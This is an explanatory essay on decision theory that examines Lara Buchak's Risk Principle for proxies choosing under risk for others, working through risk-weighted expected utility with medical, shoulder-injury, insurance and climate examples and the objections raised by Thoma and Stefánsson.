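# Deferring to the most risk-averse reasonable attitude when choosing for others

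## What is an attitude to risk, and why does someone choosing for another need one?

People often take risks on behalf of others, as when a daughter consents to surgery for her unconscious father or a trustee invests money that a child will inherit. The person who chooses is the proxy, and the person who lives with the result is the principal. A proxy needs to know how likely the possible outcomes are and how good or bad each would be for the principal. A growing number of decision theorists (people who study how to choose when the outcome is uncertain) think this is not enough, because two rational people can agree about all of it and still choose differently if their attitudes to risk differ. An attitude to risk is how far someone will accept worse bad outcomes in exchange for better good ones. Proxies frequently do not know the principal's attitude. Lara Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks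 behind the Veil of Ignorance*, proposed a rule for them called the Risk Principle, under which a proxy follows the principal's attitude if it is known and otherwise chooses as the most risk-averse reasonable person would.

Johanna Thoma gives a medical example of the problem in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022). A patient with a life-threatening condition can have one of two treatments. One will certainly shorten her life by 2 years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and a 90% chance of not shortening it at all. Neither treatment changes the quality of her life, and she values each remaining year equally, so losing 18 years is nine times as bad for her as losing 2.

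On average, she loses 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 years by taking the gamble, which is slightly less than 2, so someone who goes by the average would take it. But a patient might understandably give up an extra fifth of a year, on average, to avoid a 10% chance of losing 18 years. Thoma's intuition is that both choices are rational. If she is right, the probabilities and values alone do not determine what the patient should do.

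Now suppose the patient cannot choose and her brother has to. Even if he knows the odds and exactly how she values each outcome, he cannot work out which treatment to pick, because those facts don't determine how much the chance of the terrible outcome should count. Comparing 1.8 with 2 and picking the gamble doesn't avoid the question, because it applies an attitude to risk called risk neutrality, which ranks options by the probability-weighted average of the value of their outcomes.

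Health economists measure the benefit of treatments in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a year in good health. The quality weights are meant to reflect how people themselves value different states of health. But as Thoma (2025) observes in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions*, analysts traditionally compare risky treatments in a risk-neutral way, whatever the population's attitudes to risk.

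### Risk-weighted expected utility

In the standard theory, decision theorists give each outcome a number, its utility, for how good it is for the person concerned. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, adds one more element to this calculation. It belongs to a family of theories that goes back to the economist John Quiggin's work in 1982.

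The calculation runs from the bottom up. List an option's outcomes from worst to best. The person is sure of getting at least the worst one, so that counts in full. Then add each step up to the next-best outcome, weighted according to the chance of doing at least that well. In ordinary expected utility, the weight simply is that chance. In Buchak's version the weight is r(p), where p is the chance and r is the person's risk function. For outcomes o₁ (the worst) to oₙ (the best), with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and utilities u:

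$$REU = u(o_1) + r(p_2 + \dots + p_n)\,[u(o_2) - u(o_1)] + \dots + r(p_n)\,[u(o_n) - u(o_{n-1})]$$

If r(p) = p, this is expected utility written in an unusual order, and the person is risk-neutral.

If each lost year counts as −1, the certain loss is worth −2 to everybody, because it involves no chance. The gamble has a worst outcome of −18 and a 90% chance of an 18-year improvement on that, so its value is −18 + r(0.9) × 18, where r is the patient's risk function. For a risk-neutral patient, r(0.9) = 0.9, so the gamble is worth −1.8 and is the better choice. A patient with r(p) = p² gives the 90% chance a weight of 0.81, so for her the gamble is worth −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42. She should choose the certain loss, even if it were 3 years instead of 2.

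Much less caution than that is enough to change the choice. The two treatments rank equally when r(0.9) is 16/18, or about 0.889, so a patient who discounts the 90% chance by little more than one percentage point prefers the certain loss. A brother who is even slightly wrong about his sister's attitude can therefore pick the treatment she would have refused.

There are other attitudes she might have, and some of them move the value of the gamble a long way:

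| Attitude | Risk function | Weight on the 90% chance of no loss | Value of the gamble (life-years) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-inclined | r(p) = √p | 0.95 | −0.92 | Gamble |
| Risk-neutral | r(p) = p | 0.90 | −1.80 | Gamble |
| Risk-averse | r(p) = p² | 0.81 | −3.42 | Certain loss |
| Worst case only | r(p) = 0 unless p = 1 | 0 | −18 | Certain loss |

The risk-averse function in the table is convex. Plotted against probability, it lies below the straight line of risk neutrality, and the less likely a benefit is, the smaller its weight in proportion to its probability. (Buchak calls people with such a function "risk-avoidant".) A concave function lies above the line and gives unlikely benefits more than proportional weight. Maximin, the rule of looking only at the worst outcome, is the extreme of risk aversion and gives no weight to benefits that are less than certain. A maximin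 patient would accept the certain loss of 17 years to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing 18.

Buchak's example of someone who might leave a dull, stable job for a start-up helps show why the theory weights steps and not outcomes, which is hard to see with only two outcomes. The job has utility 4. The start-up might fail (utility 1, probability 0.2), do moderately well (utility 4, probability 0.5), do very well (utility 6, probability 0.29) or succeed spectacularly (utility 7, probability 0.01). It therefore offers a guaranteed 1, an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least 2 more on top of that, and a 1% chance of a final 1. The risk-neutral total is 4.01, slightly above the job. With r(p) = p², the three chances shrink to 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001, the total falls to 3.10, and the worker should keep the job. With r(p) = √p, the total is 4.88. Most of the disagreement comes from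 the upper steps. The spectacular success has a weight of 0.01 for the risk-neutral worker, 0.0001 for the risk-averse one and 0.1 for the risk-inclined one.

None of these people is mistaken about the odds. The patient with r(p) = p² gives the 10% chance of disaster a weight of 0.19, but she still believes its probability is 10%. Buchak disagrees on this point with Quiggin, who interprets such weights as optimistic or pessimistic beliefs. For Buchak, the risk function describes how a person trades off worse outcomes against better ones, and she argues that people have to settle this for themselves. The value and probability of each outcome do not determine how to combine the values into one, and taking the average is only one way to do it.

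### Other ways to model risk aversion

Economists usually represent risk aversion without a risk function. They keep expected utility and use a curved utility function, so that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. In the medical case, scoring the loss of 18 years as more than ten times as bad as the loss of 2 would make expected utility favour the certain loss. But the patient, by stipulation, thinks the longer loss is nine times as bad. The utility number would therefore combine how bad the outcome is for her with her dislike of risk.

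Whether that matters depends on whether the utility numbers are meant to explain choices or only to describe them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Buchak imagines two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first, but wants to be sure of having some coffee. A utility curve that flattens after the first cup describes both drinkers' choices equally well, but it explains both by the lower value of a second cup, which is true only of the first drinker.

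Bengt Hansson described the converse case, which *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2019) retells. A professional gambler refuses to stake his copy of a beloved book on an even chance of getting three copies. A decision analyst concludes that he is risk-averse. The gambler replies that he trained himself out of risk aversion long ago and just has no use for a second and third copy. An economist who only wants to describe behaviour can ignore this disagreement. A proxy can't, because she has to use what she learns from one choice to make another, and the gambler's refusal over the book doesn't show what he would want done with his savings.

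Some common choices also fit no utility curve. The best-known examples come from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most people also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference maximises expected utility only if 0.1 times the utility of $5 million is greater than 0.11 times the utility of $1 million. The second does so only if it is smaller. The risk function r(p) = p² yields both preferences if the person thinks $5 million is between about 1.2 and 3 times as good as $1 million.

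Bent utility curves also have strange implications when stakes grow. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110, however rich she was, must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any sum. A proxy who fitted a curve to someone's small bets and then used it to manage their pension could reach absurd conclusions.

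Stefánsson and Bradley agree that a curved utility function conflates two attitudes, but instead of adding a separate risk function, they let people value chances directly. A patient need not think a 10% chance of losing 18 years is exactly a tenth as bad as losing them. On this account, her attitude to risk is part of what she cares about, whereas for Buchak it is part of how she pursues what she cares about. Paul Weirich similarly proposes that an option's riskiness is itself a bad feature that lowers its expected utility.

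A newer model, in *Pure Risk* (2026), allows a person's attitude to risk to vary with what is at stake. She can be indifferent between two prizes and still treat a risk of missing one differently from a risk of missing the other. Expected utility theory rules this out because it treats prizes of equal utility as interchangeable in a gamble. If people are like this, a client's willingness to take risks with money may be poor evidence of her attitude to the risks of surgery.

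The medical example works under any of these models, and the brother faces much the same difficulty in each. For simplicity, this section uses the risk function.

### Coherent attitudes and reasonable ones

Buchak puts only weak conditions on a rational risk function. A benefit with no chance of arriving must get no weight, so r(0) = 0; a certain benefit must get full weight, so r(1) = 1; and a higher chance of a benefit must never get less weight than a lower one. Maximin meets these conditions, and so does the attitude of the patient who would give up 17 years. Both attitudes are coherent, in the sense that the preferences they produce don't contradict one another.

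Coherence is a weak requirement. Buchak points out that someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a finger scratched can meet it, and so can someone who is nearly sure that a mad scientist controls the movements of his finger, as long as the rest of their preferences and beliefs are consistent with this. Most people would still say that the first misjudges what matters and the second misjudges the evidence.

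Buchak describes a person who always stays at home because driving might end in an accident, and who misses many good things as a result. This person may not have overestimated the danger, but Buchak thinks they give the worst case too much importance and fail to appreciate what happens in all the others. Their attitude is coherent but unreasonable. The range of reasonable attitudes is narrower than the range of coherent ones, though still wide, and Buchak concedes that nobody can draw its boundary precisely. That is awkward for a rule that requires people choosing for others to use the most risk-averse reasonable attitude.

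### If only one attitude is rational

Some philosophers would reject the argument before this point, because they hold that risk neutrality is the only rational attitude. Thoma notes that philosophers often read expected utility theory this way, including moral philosophers who write about risky choices for other people. Critics find the restriction odd. *Risky Business* objects that orthodox Bayesian decision theory lets people believe and value almost anything, as long as they do so coherently, but permits only one attitude to risk.

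There are arguments for and against acting on risk aversion. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao concedes that people can reasonably differ over a one-off gamble, but argues that because each moral decision is part of a long series of choices, all but the extraordinarily risk-averse should act as though they were risk-neutral. In *Is risk aversion irrational?*, Stefánsson (2018) finds that an influential argument against even moderate risk aversion, such as refusing a coin flip between winning $200 and losing $100, relies on an assumption that defenders of risk aversion should doubt.

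For a proxy convinced that only risk neutrality is rational, most of the problem disappears. The brother multiplies 18 by 0.1, sees that the expected loss of 1.8 is less than the certain loss of 2, and chooses the gamble without needing to know how his sister feels about risk. But if she told him last year that she would always take the certain loss, he has to decide whether to respect a preference he considers irrational.

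## What does the principle tell a proxy to do, and how cautious is "within reason"?

Buchak builds the Risk Principle from two rules that she thinks people already follow. A proxy who knows which risks the principal is willing to take should choose as the principal would. A proxy who doesn't know should "err on the side of caution and choose the less risky option, within reason". The Risk Principle replaces the vague "less risky option" with the choice of someone who has "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason".

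If the patient told her brother that she would always take a certain loss over a gamble, he should take the certain loss for her, even if he would gamble in her place. If she never told him her attitude to risk, he should assume she is about as cautious as a sensible person can be. His own attitude doesn't matter in either case. In the terms of *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, the rule requires deference when the proxy knows the patient's attitude, and requires the same attitude for everybody when he doesn't.

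Buchak doesn't settle whether the proxy must know the principal's attitude in general or only towards the choice at hand, whether knowledge or consent matters, or whether the proxy should follow an unreasonable attitude. The phrase "the principal's attitude" is also ambiguous, because if the Risk Principle is right, people should often choose more cautiously for others than for themselves. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, takes the phrase to mean the attitude someone would have apart from moral constraints like the Risk Principle. On this reading, if a mother is bold with her own savings and careful with her daughter's, a proxy who manages the mother's savings should be bold.

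The principle began as one premise in an argument about fair distribution. John Harsanyi and John Rawls both asked what kind of society people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in it. This is a choice between gambles, so the answer depends on the choosers' attitude to risk. Harsanyi assumed that they would maximise expected utility and arrived at utilitarianism. Rawls assumed maximin and concluded that the position of the worst off matters most. Real people have many attitudes to risk, but Buchak needed a single one for the choosers, so she gave them the one she thinks a proxy should use for a stranger. Her result lies between Harsanyi's and Rawls's, giving more weight to worse-off people but some weight to everyone.

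One can accept the premise about proxies without accepting the rest of that argument, or the reverse. Buchak's view has also become more general since 2017. In a July 2026 talk, she presented a schema for taking risks for others, with several ways to fill it in, including one she prefers (Buchak 2026).

### Heat or ice

Buchak's main example is an acquaintance who has hurt his shoulder, is in moderate pain, and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat will relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice will do nothing for a spasm and will ease a pulled muscle a little. Buchak thinks you could reasonably choose either treatment for yourself but should choose ice for him, because you can't be sure he would accept the risk of heat. She thinks you would deserve criticism for applying heat even if he turned out to have a spasm, and even if he would have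 chosen heat himself.

She assigns no utilities to the outcomes, but some invented ones make the case easier to examine:

| | Muscle spasm | Pulled muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Relief (10) | Intense pain (0) |
| Ice | Moderate pain (4) | Mild pain (6) |

At even odds both treatments are worth 5 on average, so a risk-neutral chooser is indifferent and only an attitude to risk can break the tie. Someone with the risk function r(p) = p² values heat at 2.5 and ice at 4.5.

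Buchak contrasts this with buying ice cream for an acquaintance when you don't know whether he likes chocolate or vanilla. Neither flavour is the default, so you can pick at random, follow your own taste or choose chocolate because most people prefer it. In the shoulder case, she thinks, learning that most people would choose heat shouldn't sway you as long as a sizeable minority would refuse it.

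Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, considers the objection that people who dislike chocolate may dislike it more than others dislike vanilla, which would be a reason to buy vanilla. She replies that chocolate is then the risky choice, so the cautious default applies. That seems right, but it means the default covers many choices that look like matters of taste. A host who doesn't know a guest's tastes can treat them as an uncertainty about the outcome, which makes it risky to serve a dish that some people hate.

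### A number for the limit

In the 2019 paper, Buchak also suggests how cautious a reasonable person can be. She thinks it is not unreasonable to give the worse half of the possible consequences about five times as much weight as the better half, but that this is close to the limit. She calls the figure very speculative and says most people are far less cautious.

Mogensen, who checked the interpretation with Buchak, turns the figure into a risk function. In a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, the better one has weight r(0.5) and the worse one has weight 1 − r(0.5). If the worse outcome has five times the weight of the better one, r(0.5) is 1/6. Heat is then worth 10/6, or 1.67, and ice is worth 4 + 2/6, or 4.33, even though the two treatments are equally good on average.

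For other odds the proxy needs a whole risk function. A convenient one is r(p) = p^2.585, which equals 1/6 when p is one half. If q is the chance of a spasm, heat is worth 10 × r(q) and ice is worth 4 + 2 × r(1 − q), and the proxy can work out where heat overtakes ice:

| Attitude | Applies heat when the chance of a spasm is above |
|---|---|
| r(p) = √p | 32% |
| Risk-neutral | 50% |
| r(p) = p² | 65% |
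| Five-to-one, r(p) = p^2.585 | 71% |
| Maximin | Never, unless a spasm is certain |

This matches Buchak's view that you should apply heat if a pulled muscle is incredibly unlikely. Maximin conflicts with that view, and she rules maximin out as unreasonable because it gives no weight to good possibilities.

To support a ratio of five rather than three or ten, Buchak notes that it roughly matches a 1993 study by the health economist Eric Nord, whose subjects gave about five times as much weight to the worse-off half of a group of patients as to the better-off half. But Nord's figure describes how people share benefits among patients, and his subjects weren't nearly as cautious about risks to themselves. The figure is evidence about reasonable attitudes to risk only for someone who already thinks that worse possible outcomes should get the same extra weight as worse-off people.

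A better way to judge the number is to look at the choices a proxy would make with it. The brother in the medical example should assume that his sister would give up 4.3 years of life for certain to avoid a 10% chance of losing 18, when the average loss is only 1.8. In Buchak's example of a choice between law school and music school, a successful career has a utility of 10 as a musician and 1 as a lawyer, and failure at either has a utility of 0. Law school leads to success 99% of the time. She thinks that either choice is reasonable if the chance of success in music is 10%, that law is unreasonable if it is 98%, and that music is unreasonable if it is 0.1%. A proxy who used the five-to-one function would choose law until the chance of success in music passed about 41%, when music school is about four times as good as law school on average. Anyone who finds that too cautious has a reason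 to put the limit below five.

### When cautious people disagree

Reasonable attitudes to risk need not form a line with the most cautious at one end, although the phrase "most risk-averse" suggests that they do. The five-to-one figure fixes only one point on the risk function, and many convex functions pass through that point. Depending on which one the brother uses, the certain loss he should accept for his sister ranges from 3 to almost 12.6 years.

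Suppose that Ana has the risk function above, p^2.585. Ben gives the worst 1% of cases a weight of 30% and spreads the other 70% evenly over the rest. His function is therefore a straight line, r(p) = 0.707p, until p reaches 0.99, and then it climbs steeply to 1. The table shows how many years each would give up for certain to avoid a chance of losing 18:

| Chance of losing 18 years | Risk-neutral | Ana | Ben |
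|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.46 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 9 | 15 | 11.6 |

Ben is much more cautious about rare disasters, and Ana is more cautious about common ones. Their curves cross where the chance of escaping the loss is about 80%, so neither is more risk-averse overall.

Excluding Ben as unreasonable would not help much. Someone who gave the worst 1% of cases a weight of only 5% would be far harder to call unreasonable, and that person's curve also crosses Ana's, at about 97%. The case for excluding Ben is that he treats every small chance of disaster as if it were thirty times larger, which makes him rather like the person who never leaves home because she might have an accident. But Buchak's career example doesn't exclude him, since he would go to music school with a 98% chance of success.

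Buchak's formal definition, which is meant to cover such cases, gives each probability the lowest weight that any reasonable attitude gives it. She assumes, "tentatively", that the result is itself a convex risk function. With Ana and Ben it isn't, because the combined curve follows Ana's up to 80% and Ben's after that, and it becomes flatter where they join, which a convex curve never does.

As a result, a proxy who uses the combined curve to be cautious can choose a riskier treatment that neither Ana nor Ben prefers. Suppose two treatments each extend a patient's life by 1.6 years on average. The first offers an 80% chance of 2 extra years and a 20% chance of none. The second offers a 70% chance of 2 years, a 20% chance of 1 year and a 10% chance of none, so its outcomes are less spread out. Ana prefers the second, valuing it at 1.16 against 1.12 for the first, and Ben is indifferent. On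 the combined curve, the first is worth 1.12 and the second only 1.03, so the proxy would choose the first.

One repair is to stop looking for a single curve and return to the idea behind the rule. Buchak says that a proxy is justified in choosing an option if no reasonable person would reject it as too risky, but not if a reasonable person could. This works when the alternative to a gamble is a certain loss. Given a choice between a 1% chance of losing 18 years and a certain loss of 2, the proxy takes the certain loss because Ben would refuse the gamble. Given a choice between a 50% chance of losing 18 years and a certain loss of 13, she also takes the certain loss, because Ana would refuse the gamble.

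The test can fail when every option is risky. Suppose one treatment has a 99% chance of losing the patient 5 years and a 1% chance of losing them 18, while another has a 50% chance of losing them nothing and a 50% chance of losing them 10 years. The average losses are almost the same. Ana values the first treatment at −5.3 and the second at −8.3, so she rejects the second. Ben values them at −8.9 and −6.5, so he rejects the first. If there is no third treatment, the proxy isn't justified in choosing either one.

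The proxy could avoid this by giving each option the lowest score that any reasonable risk attitude would give it. The first treatment then scores −8.9 and the coin flip −8.3, so she chooses the coin flip. With the same method, she chooses the less spread-out treatment in the life-extension case. But the attitude that gives the lowest score changes from option to option, so she is no longer choosing as any one possible patient would. She also needs to know the whole set of reasonable attitudes, and Buchak leaves open how to describe that set.

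The other repair is to fix one function by convention. Buchak's illustration in the 2019 paper, r(p) = p^2.5, would do. It gives 2.5% of the weight to the worst 1% of consequences, 12% to the worst 5% and 82% to the worst half. Two proxies who agreed on the facts would always reach the same decision, and critics could argue about the exponent in public. But Ben may complain that he would have refused a risk the proxy took for him, and the proxy can't reply that nobody reasonable would have refused it.

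Convention seems the better choice in practice, because nobody has the complete list of reasonable attitudes that the rejection test requires. But a convention based only on the five-to-one figure would be incomplete. That figure concerns the halves of a distribution, while a proxy who consents to surgery or chooses an insurance policy worries mostly about the worst few per cent of outcomes. She needs a second limit for rare disasters, where choosing between Ana's 2.6% and Ben's 30% matters more than choosing between a ratio of four and a ratio of six.

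### What caution costs

The principle can require a proxy to act, because doing nothing can itself be a gamble. Suppose a proxy looks after the finances of a friend who is abroad and can't be reached. The friend's house has a 1% chance of suffering damage worth 100 units of utility to him. A risk-neutral proxy would pay up to 1 unit to insure against it, and a proxy using the five-to-one function would pay up to about 2.6. If the premium is 2 units, the cautious proxy has to buy the insurance, while the risk-neutral one would not.

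If the premium is 3, the cautious proxy doesn't buy the insurance either, and she knowingly leaves her friend exposed to the worst case. Under maximin, she would pay almost 100 for it. The cautious default gives worse outcomes extra weight, but only a finite amount, so a precaution can be too expensive.

Buchak makes the same point with a toy model of climate policy. For a person in the future, an industrious policy that allows unlimited emissions carries a 5% chance of a disaster with utility −10,000 and a 95% chance of an outcome worth 500. A precautionary policy cuts the chance of disaster to 1% but lowers the utility of the good outcome to 0. The industrious policy has the higher expected utility, at −25 compared with −100. With the risk function r(p) = p^2.5, it is worse, at about −764 compared with −248, so a proxy for this person should prefer the precautionary policy.

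But the cautious proxy would switch to the industrious policy if its good outcome were worth more than about 1,090, instead of 500. A risk-neutral proxy would switch at about 420. Maximin can't decide between the policies, since the worst outcome is the same under both. Buchak offers her approach as an alternative to the strong Precautionary Principle, which demands precautions whenever people can't rule out serious environmental harm. Critics complain that this principle ignores what people give up by taking precautions. Buchak's version counts those losses, but they must be a good deal larger than a risk-neutral proxy would require before they change the decision.

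### When nobody knows the odds

All of these examples give probabilities, but a proxy often has only a rough idea of them. The risk function in Buchak's theory doesn't represent how confident the proxy is in her estimate. Stefánsson's *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2019) extends the cautious default to this kind of uncertainty.

He compares two coins. One is known to be fair. The other has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. For each coin, you should be 50% confident that it will land heads, so in Buchak's theory equal bets on the two coins are worth the same. Yet many people would pay more to bet on the fair coin. Experimenters have found this preference for known chances, called ambiguity aversion, among students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives.

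Stefánsson argues that disliking unclear odds is a form of risk aversion. Someone is averse to risk in money if she prefers a gamble to another with the same average payoff but a wider spread. The fair coin is certain to give a 50% chance of winning, while the trick coin gives a chance of either 0 or 100%, which averages 50% but is more spread out. A person who prefers the fair coin is averse to risk in her chances of winning. If a proxy has to assume the most risk-averse reasonable attitude, and reasonable people often refuse options because the odds are unclear, then she also has to assume that the principal dislikes unclear odds.

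Suppose an established drug works in half of all patients with a condition. A new drug works in either all of them or none, and the evidence makes these equally likely. As far as anyone can tell, the patient has a 50% chance of a cure with either drug, but on Stefánsson's version of the rule the proxy should choose the established one.

Stefánsson notes that Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think ambiguity aversion generally isn't rational, and that Marc Fleurbaey allows it in personal choices but not in judgements about what is good for society. Stefánsson accepts that an attitude can be reasonable without being strictly rational. This makes his extension easier to defend, but it also makes the set of reasonable attitudes larger and harder to describe.

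His extension is also hard to combine with the five-to-one limit. In the theory he uses, a person prefers the fair coin if she values an even chance of a prize at more than half the value of the prize itself. Someone at the five-to-one limit values it at only a sixth, so in that theory she would prefer the trick coin. A proxy who wants to be cautious about both bad outcomes and unclear odds needs a theory that treats these as separate attitudes, with a limit on what is reasonable for each.

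## Why should caution be the default, when a missed gain can cost as much as a loss?

Two proxies could agree on how cautious a reasonable person can be and still disagree about whether to be that cautious for a stranger. The shoulder case shows why someone might object to that much caution. With the utilities from the last section, the wrong treatment leaves the acquaintance 6 points worse off than the right one would, whether he has a pulled muscle and gets heat or has a spasm and gets ice. The two injuries are equally likely, so the proxy is as likely to make this mistake with either treatment.

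Buchak thinks she should pick ice anyway. One of her arguments is about the complaints the acquaintance could reasonably make, and another is about how a proxy could justify a bad result to him. A later argument compares his possible futures to different people who each have a claim to fair treatment.

### Too risky, or not risky enough

Reasonable people differ in how much risk they would take, and the proxy doesn't know which of them she is choosing for. She should therefore choose something she could defend to any of them. Some reasonable people would reject heat as too risky, but none would reject ice as too risky, so she can defend only ice to all of them. An option passes this test if the most cautious reasonable person would accept its risks, which is why Buchak tells the proxy to choose as that person would.

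The test counts complaints about too much risk but not about too little. Someone with the risk function r(p) = √p values heat at 7.1 and ice at 5.4, so he could complain that a proxy who chose ice was too timid. If his complaint also counted, the proxy could defend neither treatment, and the argument wouldn't favor either one. Buchak rejects his complaint in her Parfit Memorial Lecture (transcript, Global Priorities Institute 2019). In her view, if someone takes a gamble for you without knowing what you want, you can complain that it was too risky but not that it wasn't risky enough. Thoma objects in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* that the 2017 paper doesn't elaborate on what justifies this asymmetry.

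Consent might explain why caution should be the default. In the lecture, Buchak describes the proxy who applies heat as taking a risk that the acquaintance didn't consent to. But he didn't consent to ice either, and ice deprives him of an even chance of full relief. If the proxy applies heat and it goes wrong, he might say that the risk wasn't worth it to him. If she applies ice and he turns out to have a spasm, he might say that the risk of heat would have been worth it. Either way, the proxy's excuse is that she didn't know. If that excuse works only when she chose ice, the argument still has to show why ice is permissible without his consent in a way that heat isn't.

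People normally need consent to harm someone, but not to leave them unhelped. That would explain why heat requires permission and ice doesn't. However, a rule based on this idea would require proxies to avoid causing harm, whereas the cautious default requires them to avoid bad outcomes whatever the cause. The difference matters in some of the cases below.

Buchak doesn't think the more cautious complaint always takes priority. In the same lecture, she tentatively rejects the view that a proxy facing unclear odds should assume the most pessimistic reasonable attitude. If the proxy used a probability from the middle of the plausible range, the principal would have no cause to complain, and Buchak sees no asymmetry between being too pessimistic and being too optimistic. She explains that an attitude to unclear odds is about how beliefs relate to evidence, while an attitude to risk is about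 how much a possible outcome should count in a decision.

Stefánsson accepts Buchak's rule for risk but reaches the opposite conclusion about unclear odds. In his example, a new drug cures either everyone or no one, and he thinks a patient who received it could validly complain, while Buchak's view implies that the patient couldn't. Because they share the rule but disagree this much about which complaints are valid, the rule needs support from something other than intuitions about complaints.

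### Justifying a bad result

The 2017 paper has a fuller argument, which starts after the outcome is known. Suppose a proxy chose one option and another would have turned out better. If the principal asks why she didn't choose the other one, she has to point to an advantage her choice had in a different state of the world. If he has a spasm and she used ice, she has a good answer, because he might have had a pulled muscle and heat would then have caused intense pain. If he has a pulled muscle and she used heat, she can say that he might have had a spasm, which heat would have relieved. Buchak thinks this second answer sounds irresponsible. She concludes that a proxy needs a stronger justification when the principal ends up in a relatively bad state than when he ends up in a relatively good one.

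This rules out risk neutrality as the default, because a risk-neutral proxy treats a disappointment in a bad state as needing the same justification as an equally large one in an equally likely good state. It also rules out maximin, because someone who does fairly well can still ask why he didn't do better, and a proxy who looks only at the worst case gives that question no weight. The default therefore lies in between. Buchak sets it at the most cautious reasonable attitude, because some people need less justification than others when things go badly, but no one can reasonably need more than someone with that attitude does.

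The same argument explains deference. If the proxy knows that the acquaintance would have accepted the risk of heat, she can now justify taking it, however things turn out, because it was worth it to him.

Buchak's argument for defaulting to the cautious limit has a gap. In risk-weighted expected utility, the weights on the worse and better halves of a gamble add up to 1. A person at the five-to-one limit gives the worse half 83% of the weight and the better half 17%, while someone with r(p) = √p gives them 29% and 71%. So anyone who needs less justification than the cautious person for a bad result needs more justification for missing a good one. Buchak is right that nobody can reasonably demand more in the worse half than the most cautious reasonable person, but the same reasoning applied to the better half, where the boldest reasonable person demands the most, would make boldness the default.

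A better reply to the objection is to compare how badly off the acquaintance is after each mistake. If heat goes wrong, he is in intense pain, at 0, and if ice goes wrong, he is in moderate pain, at 4. He has missed 6 points either way. If a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, he has a stronger complaint about heat even though the mistakes are equally large. This doesn't count the pain twice, because the utilities measure how bad the pain is for him and the extra weight measures how strong a claim he has on the proxy. Many people reason the same way when they give priority to the sickest patients without believing that those patients benefit more.

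This seems to be the strongest reason for caution, but it supports only some caution. The shoulder case has even odds and equal averages, so any extra weight on the worse state favours ice. The example therefore can't show that the proxy should go as far as five to one. Buchak acknowledges that someone could defend a version of the Risk Principle with a less cautious default.

How much this matters is clearer in the medical case, where the brother chooses between a certain loss of life and a 10% chance that his sister loses 18 years. Suppose that the certain loss is 4 years. At the five-to-one limit, the gamble is worth −4.3, so he should choose the certain loss:

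| Sister's actual attitude | Gamble is worth | Cost to her, by her own attitude, if her brother chooses wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Five-to-one limit | −4.3 | 0.3 years, if he gambles |
| Risk-neutral | −1.8 | 2.2 years, if he takes the certain loss |
| r(p) = √p | −0.9 | 3.1 years, if he takes the certain loss |

If he follows the cautious default, he protects a very cautious sister from a mistake she would barely mind, but risks a much larger mistake if she is neutral or bold. The stronger claim of a person at the bottom doesn't justify this. To defend it, one has to say that any reasonable person can veto a risk she dislikes even slightly, while nobody can veto caution however much she dislikes it, which again treats complaints one-sidedly.

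In the shoulder case, the same comparison favours caution. Judged by his own attitude to risk, a person at the five-to-one limit loses 2.7 points if he gets heat, and someone with r(p) = √p loses 1.7 if he gets ice. But a person who gave the better half five times the weight of the worse half would also lose 2.7 from ice, so whether ice is the safer guess depends on whether anyone can reasonably be that bold. Buchak says in the lecture that it isn't very reasonable to jump out of an aeroplane with a homemade parachute, but she gives no number for how bold a reasonable person can be. Her speculative five-to-one figure, from her 2019 paper on climate change, concerns only the cautious limit. If the limit on reasonable boldness is stricter than the limit on reasonable caution, a proxy has a reason to lean towards caution that doesn't require her to dismiss anybody's complaint.

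### A person's possible selves

Buchak describes a risk function in two ways. It can be a balance between prudence, which means making sure the worst possibilities aren't too bad, and venturesomeness, which means making the best ones as good as possible. Or it can be a view about how to divide benefits among a person's possible future selves. Only the second description might give a proxy a reason to favour prudence on behalf of a stranger, and Thoma reports that Buchak used it to defend the cautious default in an unpublished 2021 manuscript. Luc Bovens, another philosopher who writes about risky choices for others, also describes caution in this second way.

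If the acquaintance were two people, one with a spasm and one with a pulled muscle, heat would give the first 10 and the second 0, while ice would give them 4 and 6. The total is 10 either way, but most people would think ice fairer because heat leaves one of them with nothing. If a proxy should be as fair to one person's possible selves as she would be to two patients, she should choose ice for the acquaintance too.

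But a single person at risk differs from a pair of patients. A patient who is certain to get 0 so that someone else can get 10 has no prospect of benefiting, whereas the acquaintance has an even chance of getting 10. Buchak accepts that this matters when people choose for themselves, since the person who loses in one state is also the person who gains in the other. Most people also seem to accept more risk in their own lives than inequality among other people, a pattern that the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve call "the shift". Buchak's explanation is that individuals may use whatever attitude to risk they like for themselves, while the weight that society gives to the worst off should match the most cautious reasonable attitude. She describes fair distribution as "rational prudence on behalf of a stranger whose preferences you don't know".

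Thoma raises a different problem. If a worst-off self has a claim to fair treatment, it isn't clear why he should lose it when the proxy learns the principal's attitude. Suppose the acquaintance says he would take heat. On this view, he is asking the proxy to give one self 10 and the other 0. If a stranger asked her to divide benefits between two patients that way, his request wouldn't make the division fair. An argument meant to support caution for strangers therefore also supports caution for people who have said they are willing to take risks, which contradicts the other half of the Risk Principle.

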